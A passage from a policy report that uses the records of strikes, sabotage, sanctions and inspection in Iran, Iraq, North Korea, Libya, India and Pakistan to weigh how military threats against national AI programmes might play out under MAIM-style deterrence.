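The United States and China most resemble Narang's sprinters. Both have the money and expertise to replace a lost data centre, and both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. There are almost no recorded attacks on the nuclear facilities of such states. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at the Dimona reactor in Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, but the missiles landed far from the reactor. The modest success of raids on Iraq and Syria is therefore poor evidence that a missile strike on a leading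 AI developer would work as well.

A smaller country's AI programme might be more like Osirak, with one large site and foreign companies supplying the essential equipment. The suppliers' reaction to an attack could then matter more than the damage. If American companies kept selling chips to the country, it could rebuild. If they stopped, it might have to choose, as Iraq did, between giving up and finding a slower way to continue in secret.

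An important weakness of the comparison is that Osirak had produced nothing when Israel destroyed it, whereas an AI developer that lost a data centre could probably still use its existing models while it rebuilt.

An attack could also make the next project harder to monitor. Under MAIM, states hold back partly because rivals can observe their projects. After the 1981 strike, inspectors still knew a good deal about Osirak but almost nothing about the programme that replaced it. If a government moved its AI research to secret sites after a strike, its rivals might similarly end up monitoring the wrong buildings.

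## Iran's nuclear programme under sabotage, sanctions and bombing

Iraq and Syria each lost a reactor in a single raid. Iran has faced threats of attack for more than twenty years, as well as cyberattack, assassinations, sanctions and two bombing campaigns. Its response has changed several times. It built a plant inside a mountain, accepted strict limits in return for sanctions relief, exceeded them after the United States left the agreement, and then kept inspectors away from the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed.

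Most of the dispute is about enriched uranium. About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Centrifuges raise that share by separating out the heavier atoms. Removing 860 heavier atoms from the original 1,000 leaves 140 and brings the share to 5 per cent, enough for most power stations. At 20 per cent, 35 atoms remain; at 60 per cent, about 12; and at 90 per cent, the usual level for a bomb, about eight. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but a state with uranium at 60 per cent has still done nearly all the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

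The table shows how the programme and the inspectors' access to it changed. Most of the figures come from the IAEA, but the 2025 total is a think tank's estimate.

| Date | Centrifuges | Highest enrichment | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009, before Stuxnet's main attack | 4,920 enriching | Under 5% | Regular visits to Natanz; Fordow still secret |
| February 2011, after Stuxnet | 5,184 enriching at the main Natanz plant | About 20% | Regular visits to Natanz and Fordow |
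| November 2013, before the interim agreement | About 19,000 installed, 10,000 enriching | About 20% | Regular visits to Natanz and Fordow |
| January 2016, 2015 agreement in force | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 could enrich | 3.67% | Centrifuge workshops and, on request, undeclared sites as well |
| Early April 2021, before the Natanz explosion | About 7,000 at the two main plants | 20% | Declared nuclear sites only |
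| Early June 2025, before the first bombing | About 22,000 installed | 60% | Near-daily inspections of declared sites |
| February 2026, before the second war | Unknown | Unknown | Undamaged sites only |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Bushehr power station only |

### A second plant inside a mountain

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran let inspectors in and suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany. From December 2003 it also applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the IAEA see more places and more records. After the talks failed, Iran dropped the protocol and resumed enrichment in early 2006. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December.

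In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that they already knew about it. The plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain on a military base near the city of Qom and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA that, because of threats to attack its existing plant at Natanz, it had asked its civil-defence organisation for a protected site where enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed.

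That is unusually direct evidence of a government hardening and dispersing a programme because of a threat, though Iran had an incentive to offer an innocent explanation after being caught. The need for protection doesn't explain why Iran kept the plant secret from the IAEA. American officials pointed out that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a power station but could make enough material for about one bomb a year.

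After Fordow's existence became public, Iran let inspectors visit regularly, and the rock still protected the centrifuges. Iran could therefore harden a site and still open it to inspection.

### How much did Stuxnet slow enrichment?

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. It spread between computers until it reached the controllers that set the centrifuges' speed, then made the machines spin too fast or too slowly while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Iran's engineers were used to centrifuges breaking and seem to have taken some time to suspect an attack.

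Inspectors kept visiting Natanz throughout. They found 4,920 centrifuges enriching uranium in May 2009 and 3,772 in August 2010, a fall of 23 per cent. By February 2011 the number had recovered to 5,184. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, used the inspectors' counts to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines. Some of those would have failed even without sabotage.

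Iran's output of low-enriched uranium gas rose despite the Stuxnet attack, from about 920 kilograms in the year to October 2009 to about 1,420 kilograms in the following year, because the remaining machines ran better. Lewis (2020) repeats a claim that the operation set Iran back by 18 months to two years. That is possible only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, since output rose during the attack. The German security specialist Ralph Langner warns in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the result is unclear, because outsiders do not know how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

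The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyberattacks like Stuxnet are hard to build and only slightly increase a strong state's power over a weak one. He later came to see Stuxnet as one part of two decades of covert campaigns, according to a notice from the Hertie School in Berlin. Gunmen and bombers also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012.

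Iran replaced the broken centrifuges at Natanz and kept adding more. It had begun enriching uranium to 20 per cent in February 2010, before anyone had publicly identified Stuxnet, and in 2011 it announced that it would move that work to Fordow. It also expanded its own hacking capability, and American prosecutors later accused Iranian hackers of attacking American banks. International inspections continued, so other governments could still measure how quickly Natanz recovered.

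### Sanctions and the 2015 agreement

Sanctions hurt Iran much more than Stuxnet did. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled payments for the oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than a million in 2013. But Iran kept installing centrifuges, and had about 19,000 when it reached an interim agreement in November 2013.

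Iran reached the final agreement with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom in July 2015. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. It kept 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment at Natanz and another 1,044 at Fordow that it could not use for enrichment, and it shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia. In January 2016 it began applying the Additional Protocol again. In return, the Security Council agreed to end its earlier sanctions resolutions once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the Council's text.

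Supporters of sanctions credit them with getting Iran to negotiate. The timing fits, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to get sanctions lifted. But Iran had offered to limit enrichment in 2005, when it had far fewer centrifuges and faced much lighter sanctions. The Europeans and Americans refused because they wanted Iran to do no enrichment. Before Rouhani's election, in secret talks in Oman that began in 2012, American officials suggested that they might accept a small enrichment programme under inspection.

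The earlier condition for compliance, (p − q) × H > V, helps separate the two explanations. Sanctions raised H, the harm from refusing, while the new American offer lowered V, what Iran would lose by giving in. Suppose Iran valued its whole enrichment programme at 100 and would lose 40 by accepting limits on it. If sanctions did 60 of harm, were certain to continue after a refusal and had a 10 per cent chance of continuing after an agreement, the pressure to comply would be 54, enough to obtain limits but not to end the programme. If the sanctions were half as severe, the pressure would be 27, too little to obtain even limits.

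After leaving the agreement in 2018, the United States cut Iran's oil exports even further than before, but it again demanded an end to enrichment, along with changes to Iran's missile programme and foreign policy. Iran refused. The comparison with 2013 suggests that the terms mattered a great deal, although Iran also had less reason by then to believe that sanctions relief would last. Sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to bargain in 2013, but an agreement was probably possible because the United States dropped its demand for an end to enrichment.

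### The United States withdraws

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran complied for another year while it asked European governments to make up for the lost trade. In 2019 it began breaking the limits in small steps, about every two months. It raised enrichment from 3.67 to 4.5 per cent in July and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November.

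At first Iran let inspections continue under the full rules. This made sense for a government trying to frighten other governments back into the agreement, because the IAEA's reports made each step believable. Iran could also reverse most of the steps if it got what it wanted.

Iran gave inspectors less access after two more attacks in 2020. In July an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, and in November assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies considered the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran announced a replacement hall under a nearby mountain, which outsiders call Pickaxe Mountain. Its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and less cooperation with inspectors if sanctions continued. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards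 Agreement* (2026). That same month, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and a rule requiring it to declare new nuclear sites as soon as it decides to build them.

### Did sabotage cause the move to 60 per cent?

On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many of its centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and announced two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, which it began doing within the week. President Rouhani called the decision an answer to the saboteurs' malice.

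Iran was already moving towards higher enrichment before the explosion, so the explosion may not have been the only cause of the increase. It had started enriching to 20 per cent in January, and in February its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said that it might go to 60 per cent if the country needed it. Talks on restoring the 2015 agreement had also opened in Vienna five days before the explosion, which gave Iran another reason to show that it could still escalate.

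A senior diplomat told Reuters that Natanz was running 20 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in late May, down from between 35 and 37 before the blast. Iran had therefore lost output and was making up for it by enriching to a higher level. It produced little at first, with less than three kilograms enriched to 60 per cent by late May.

The sabotage probably decided when Iran took this step, and may have persuaded its leaders to jump straight from 20 to 60 per cent. It is much less likely to have caused the longer rise in enrichment, which had begun in 2019. Iran also reacted in a similar way to pressure that involved no explosion. After the IAEA's board censured it in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60 per cent uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

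Another attack, in June 2021, damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. It also destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras there and damaged another. Iran removed all four cameras, said it suspected the saboteurs had used them, and did not allow replacements until December. Bombing later disrupted inspections in a similar way across the country.

### The strikes of June 2025

By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, more than twice as much as in the previous October. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported that this would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA had said before the war that it had no indication of a systematic programme to build a weapon. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi: We Have Reached Impasse on Safeguards Issues with Iran* reported that the agency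 also had large gaps in its knowledge, and that Iran had barred some of the agency's enrichment experts from the inspection team.

The IAEA's board declared on 12 June that Iran was in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran told the agency that day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning. On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with aircraft and missiles, using its largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz.

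Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the campaign disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output at those plants. The strikes also destroyed facilities at Isfahan for turning uranium gas into the metal Iran would need for a bomb. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the strikes had delayed Iran "considerably" but that a country with its knowledge could rebuild.

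As the attack began, Iran told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material, but never explained what they were. It may have moved some of its uranium before the bombing, or left it in tunnels that survived. In either case, the attackers could count destroyed buildings more easily than they could trace the uranium.

### Access becomes a bargaining chip

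The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran still let inspectors back into the Bushehr nuclear power station in late August, and in September it agreed in Cairo on procedures for their return to other sites.

The Cairo arrangement lasted only until November. Britain, France and Germany had restored the old UN sanctions, citing Iran's breaches of the 2015 agreement. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but suspend the arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). Iran formally ended the arrangement after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution on 20 November.

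By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear site at least once, except for a power station in the early stages of construction, but they had not visited any of the damaged sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. Without access, inspectors could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

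Iran told the IAEA that month that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable" and that ending the threats would allow more cooperation. Grossi replied that a treaty obligation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. This was the agency's legal position, but it gave Iran no assurance against another attack. The IAEA could not offer that assurance because it does not control Israel or the United States.

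### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with technical talks due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, starting the war in which Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres. The June 2025 campaign had also begun two days before a planned round of American–Iranian talks. The two attacks gave Iran's leaders reason to think that negotiating would not protect them, which raises q, the chance of harm despite compliance.

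In March 2026 satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, a material used in some reactors. One strike damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. The IAEA's reports that June contained very little new, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. The agency had no way to measure the effect of three months of war, so the lack of new findings does not mean the effect was small.

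A ceasefire followed in April, and on 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum. According to a Persian text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the two sides agreed that a final settlement would deal with the enriched uranium, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as one method. Dilution would have removed the immediate danger without requiring Iran to hand over the material. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse mainly to a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, so the collapse is weak evidence about whether the nuclear terms could have worked.

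The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. An American naval blockade continued, and the International Monetary Fund projected that Iran's economy would shrink by 7.6 per cent in 2026. Al-Sharif (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course* that the blockade has not changed Tehran's terms and has strengthened hard-liners who oppose talks. Iran's parliament is considering a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would end its legal duty to admit inspectors.

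On 1 December Trump told reporters, "We're not looking really for an agreement" (National Herald, *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions*). Days earlier he had said Iran still had a chance to make a deal. If Iran believes the later statement, it has little to gain from concessions, because there is no offer to accept.

### What outsiders know by late 2026

Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where its enriched uranium is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) lists as unaccounted for 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in the tunnels at Isfahan. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said in November that not "a single particle" would leave the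 country, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

The IAEA still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is, or whether it has ever contained nuclear material. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels. Iran says the plant came under attack but has not let inspectors check. The number of centrifuges is also unknown. The IAEA lost access to the workshops in 2021, so Iran could have built spare machines before the bombing and stored them elsewhere.

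*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction activity at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time. Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* gives estimates that parts of the site lie 80 to 100 metres under granite, possibly deeper than Fordow. Inspectors have never been inside, and neither Israel nor the United States attacked it in June 2025.

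Iran said in 2020 that the Pickaxe Mountain site would be used to make centrifuges. It could also hold an enrichment plant or some of the work that the bombing destroyed at Isfahan. NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) notes that the imagery analysts could not confirm or refute an Israeli claim that Iran had already moved centrifuges there. Pezeshkian agreed that pictures were not enough and called for the IAEA to check the site, but Iran did not arrange a visit.

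Another underground site, near Behjatabad, lies midway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Visible work began there in December 2025. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Newsweek that it could be a missile base (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). Without inspectors, it is hard to rule out a nuclear purpose for any new tunnel in the region.

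The timing of the work at Pickaxe Mountain is good evidence that Iran responded to the bombing by building underground. Iran had started the project after the sabotage of 2020, so the later strikes seem to have sped up a response that was already under way.

### Destroying equipment and losing sight of the rest

The United States and Israel destroyed far more equipment in 12 days than Stuxnet had damaged in a year, but they also lost most of the information inspectors had been providing. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily and aimed to detect any missing highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026, the agency had gone more than a year without being able to check whether any was missing.

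Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much warning the attackers still have. The warning is the time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, minus the time other governments would take to notice. In an invented example, if Iran had needed six months and inspectors would have noticed after one, the warning would have been five months. If bombing lengthened the building time to 18 months but also lengthened the detection time to 15, the warning would fall to three. Nobody can supply real numbers while the uranium and centrifuges are missing.

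Defenders of the strikes can answer that monitoring a stockpile does not stop it from growing. By 2025 Iran was so close to weapons-grade material that even prompt detection might have left little time to respond. Inspections had also been getting worse for four years before the bombing. Israel and the United States have their own spies, who may see what the IAEA cannot. Trump said of Pickaxe Mountain that "we know everybody that's moving" there.

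But Washington has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and scientists, which suggests its knowledge is incomplete. Iran complained that the reward could turn IAEA inspectors into spies, which gives it another excuse to exclude them. It already argues that attackers used the agency's work as legal cover, because military action followed critical IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information, but he cannot stop a government that reads his inspectors' findings about a site from bombing it.

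The loss of inspection also makes it harder to end the conflict. If Iran dismantled its remaining centrifuges, it could not prove it without admitting inspectors, and the United States would have little reason to take its word. But Iran fears that admitting inspectors would help the next attacker.

### What carries over to AI

Iran could hide its enriched uranium, the most valuable product of its programme, because it took up little space. A model's weights are even easier to hide, so an attacker that destroyed a data centre might be just as unsure of what survived. The comparison is weaker for training, because a state needs power to train large models, whereas Iran can leave uranium in a tunnel for years without any.

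No international agency inspects AI projects as the IAEA inspected Natanz. The sources of information an attacker would lose are less formal, such as published research, chip purchases, company announcements and researchers who talk to colleagues abroad. A government whose data centre had just been bombed could cut off much of this information within weeks. Any inspections the two sides had agreed on, as MAIM's proponents recommend, would also be at risk, because the attacked state would know that the information it had shared to prevent an attack could have helped its rival plan one.

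## Agreements reached under threat by North Korea, Libya, India and Pakistan

Iran and the United States have not reached a lasting settlement, partly because neither trusts the other to keep its promises. Other governments have reached agreements on nuclear weapons while fearing attack or sanctions. North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994, and Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003. India and Pakistan kept their programmes but agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites.

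### North Korea's plutonium freeze

In the spring of 1994 North Korea ejected international inspectors from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and began unloading fuel from a small reactor. Two American officials who were then preparing for war later wrote that the country was a few months from extracting enough plutonium for about six bombs. According to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*, they had a detailed plan to destroy the reactor with precision-guided bombs and were confident that this would not cause a meltdown, but they thought war would probably follow.

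The National Security Archive (2014), which publishes declassified American records, quotes South Korea's defence minister warning his American counterpart, William Perry, that April that in another war "the country will be totally wiped out". Perry planned for war but understood that it would kill many people, according to the Archive's records. North Korea could therefore make a strong counter-threat with conventional weapons. Under the previous president, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney had also feared that talk of military action would endanger diplomacy, according to other records from the Archive.

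iNFOnews quotes Perry as saying years later that Washington "really meant it" when it refused to let North Korea build a bomb. Whether North Korea's leaders believed this is harder to establish, because their records are closed. Former president Jimmy Carter met the country's leader, Kim Il Sung, and helped to arrange a deal. On 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, ending what the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* calls an 18-month crisis.

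North Korea agreed to shut down its working 5-megawatt reactor and leave idle a partly built plant for extracting plutonium. It also agreed to stop building 50- and 200-megawatt reactors, according to KEDO, the international consortium set up to provide new reactors. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Agreed Framework Text* (2021) gives a one-month deadline for the freeze, which the IAEA would monitor.

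In return, North Korea would receive two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation, gives 2003 as the target completion date. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

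Both sides kept their leverage at the start. North Korea did not have to dismantle its old reactors until the new ones were complete, and its spent fuel stayed in the country. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that a full IAEA accounting of North Korea's nuclear material would also come later. The United States could withhold the oil or stop work on the new reactors. V, the loss from complying, was fairly small for North Korea because it could restart its programme if the rewards stopped.

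### What the freeze prevented

The freeze on plutonium production held for eight years, according to Nicholas Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019). During that time North Korea did not extract the plutonium in its stored fuel, which was enough for about six bombs. The freeze may have mattered even more for two unfinished reactors, which North Korea never completed. Together they would have had 50 times the power capacity of the working reactor, and power largely determines how much plutonium a reactor produces.

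The inspectors at Yongbyon could not see the uranium enrichment programme that North Korea secretly started elsewhere. Miller says this violated the spirit of the deal, but he points out that the United States had already repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief. Congress had refused to pay for the reactors, and the consortium poured the first concrete only in August 2002.

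American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment that October. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted the plutonium and tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, less than four years after the inspectors left.

If North Korea had needed the same four years starting in 1994, it could have tested a bomb in 1998, which would put the delay at about eight years. The true delay was probably shorter, because North Korean engineers could work on weapon designs while the reactor stood idle. Still, eight years is within the range of the more favourable estimates for Israel's raid on Iraq, and the Agreed Framework did not risk a war in Korea.

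### Libya's secret talks

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up much more than North Korea did. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* traces his decision to secret talks with the United States and Britain that began in May 1999. The United Nations had just suspended its sanctions on Libya, after Gaddafi handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. Separate American sanctions remained.

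Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says Libya offered at the first meeting to end its nuclear, chemical and other weapons programmes. The Americans put Lockerbie first, partly because the victims' families insisted and partly because intelligence reports described no imminent danger from Libyan weapons.

Libya meanwhile kept buying nuclear equipment. In September 2000 it received two advanced centrifuges, and it ordered 10,000 more. Just over a year later A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a nuclear black market, supplied it with a bomb design. Libya may not have meant its 1999 offer, or it may have wanted more to bargain with.

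In 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Gaddafi that a deal on Libya's weapons would bring normal relations, reportedly with President Bush's agreement. Talks were well advanced by October 2003, when the United States and its allies stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge equipment to Libya. Soon afterwards Libya let American and British experts into its weapons sites. One observer thought Libyan officials had discussed such visits only in general terms until the seizure showed them how much the two governments knew.

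On 19 December Libya announced that it would eliminate its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and would admit inspectors immediately. The United States began easing its sanctions the following April and lifted most of the rest in September.

### Fear of invasion or hope of relief?

Cheney, by then vice president, credited the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and noted that Libya's announcement came days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Richard Armitage, deputy secretary of state in the same administration, said the capture "didn't have anything to do" with it. Jentleson and Whytock think that seeing another Arab ruler fall may have focused Gaddafi's thinking, but that force was probably not the most important factor. The war could even have made him feel safer, because it overstretched the American military.

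They give more weight to sanctions, although Libya was not short of money. Its oil revenue rose from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year from 2000 to 2003. But much of its oil industry used American technology, and sanctions kept it from buying new equipment. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had searched junkyards for old parts to recondition.

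Assurances also mattered to Libya, whose negotiators repeatedly sought promises that Washington wanted to change the country's policy and not its government. Before Gaddafi handed over the Lockerbie suspects, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan assured him that Britain and the United States would not use the trial to undermine his regime. Gaddafi wanted a similar promise before he would conclude the 2003 agreement.

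Some American officials wanted to ask for more. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly argued for adding democracy and human rights to the talks. The British persuaded the White House to keep John Bolton, an official who favoured regime change, off the negotiating team.

The 1999 offer is the best evidence that Libya would have made a deal without the Iraq war. But it comes from Indyk, who was defending his own diplomacy, and Libya's later purchases suggest otherwise. Fear and assurance may also have worked together. The invasion of Iraq probably raised Gaddafi's estimate of p, the chance of harm after refusing. It could also have raised his estimate of q, the chance of harm after complying, since Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes years before the invasion. Lowering q again would have required a believable promise not to harm Libya if it complied.

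Libya also had less to lose than the equipment it sought suggests. Analysts later concluded that intelligence agencies had overestimated its abilities when they judged that it could build a nuclear warhead by 2007. Gaddafi gave up a distant prospect of a bomb in return for investment in his country's main industry.

### The lesson North Korea drew from Libya

In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces advanced on rebels in Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians. NATO bombed Libya for seven months, and rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow him rather than to protect civilians. The campaign would hardly reassure another ruler thinking about disarming, even if its defenders could reply that nobody had promised to stand aside while Gaddafi crushed a revolt.

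Within days of the first air strikes on Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, then attacked it. After testing a bomb in January 2016, North Korea again cited the fates of Gaddafi and Saddam. North Korea had already tested two nuclear weapons by 2011, so Libya's fate cannot explain why it built them. But Gaddafi's death gave North Korea a good reason, or at least a good excuse, to keep them.

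Miller sees Libya as part of a pattern in which the United States punished governments that had limited their programmes. Iraq remained under crippling sanctions after it disarmed, and Iran faced new ones after 2018. Miller recommends faster sanctions relief and earlier consultation with Congress, so that later American leaders are less likely to undo an agreement.

### India and Pakistan's yearly exchange of lists

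In the 1980s Pakistani leaders feared that India would bomb their enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor. They warned that they would strike back at Indian nuclear sites. One of the most important, at Trombay, was on the edge of Bombay, so India also had much to lose.

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. Each government must tell the other on 1 January every year which installations the agreement covers, according to *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The agreement came into force in January 1991, and the first exchange of lists took place a year later.

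The exchanges continued after May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones. On 1 January 2026 diplomats handed over the lists simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad. India's foreign ministry called it the 35th consecutive exchange, according to *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets* (Husain, 2026). The two countries have therefore not missed a year since 1992, despite nuclear tests in 1998 and a war in 1999. Relations remained poor in other ways, and India was also asking for access to 35 civilian prisoners and fishermen in Pakistani custody, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (Rediff, 2026).

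The agreement between India and Pakistan covers reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold nuclear material, but not ordinary air bases or command posts. India struck several Pakistani air bases in May 2025. One was near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, so an attack that complied with the agreement could still have alarmed the people responsible for the weapons.

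The agreement does not provide for inspections, and neither government publishes its list. Each decides which sites to declare and could leave out a secret one. During the 2025 fighting, rumours spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, a Pakistani military area with a history of nuclear weapons work. India's air force denied it. Without the lists, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement covered the site.

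It is unclear how much the agreement itself restrains either country. Pakistan's ability to retaliate had probably made a raid on Kahuta less attractive by 1988, and its nuclear weapons later made one far more dangerous. But military planners can at least use the lists to identify sites to avoid, which could prevent an accidental attack on a reactor.

### Why sanctions work better as threats

These agreements are all cases in which governments came to terms, so they do not show how often threats succeed. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) looked at countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, including those that had never sought a bomb. He also compiled a record of American nonproliferation sanctions and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way,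 but the threat of sanctions had kept other countries from starting one.

Miller's explanation is that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons program. A government that depends on the United States for trade, aid or military protection has a lot to lose, so it holds back if it believes the threat. The governments that go ahead depend little on the United States or want a bomb very badly, so sanctions fall on the countries least likely to give in.

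Suppose the threat of sanctions deters eight of ten governments that want a bomb. If the other two continue their programmes under sanctions, the record will show two failures and no successes, even though the threat stopped most of the programmes.

In *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller found that sanctions had succeeded in only three of 22 cases after a nuclear programme had begun, according to a review by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019). The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

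Miller thinks imposed sanctions work mainly when they surprise the target. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress passed laws in the 1970s that made sanctions much more likely. Iran, which gave way for a time, may have expected sanctions from the United States but not from so many other countries. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller adds that the target must also depend on the United States.

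The broad trend fits Miller's argument. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. But Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer of Miller's book, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of the American laws. Miller's statistics allow for whether each country had joined the treaty, though the treaty may also have influenced countries that stayed out. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, notes that supplier countries began restricting nuclear exports in the mid-1970s.

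Miller also argues that rewards work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe, a third reviewer, doubts this. He says American offers failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped.

On Miller's reasoning, American chip controls were unlikely to make China give up its AI programme, which was well under way by 2022. G42 was a more promising target because its plans depended on American technology. Threats against a particular kind of AI research might also work better before a government has invested in it. But without a clear threshold for dangerous AI research, it would be hard to know when to make them.

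### Verification, reciprocity and assurance

| | Agreed Framework | Libya's disarmament | India–Pakistan agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | IAEA monitoring of the frozen sites, with a full accounting later | American, British and international inspections | None |
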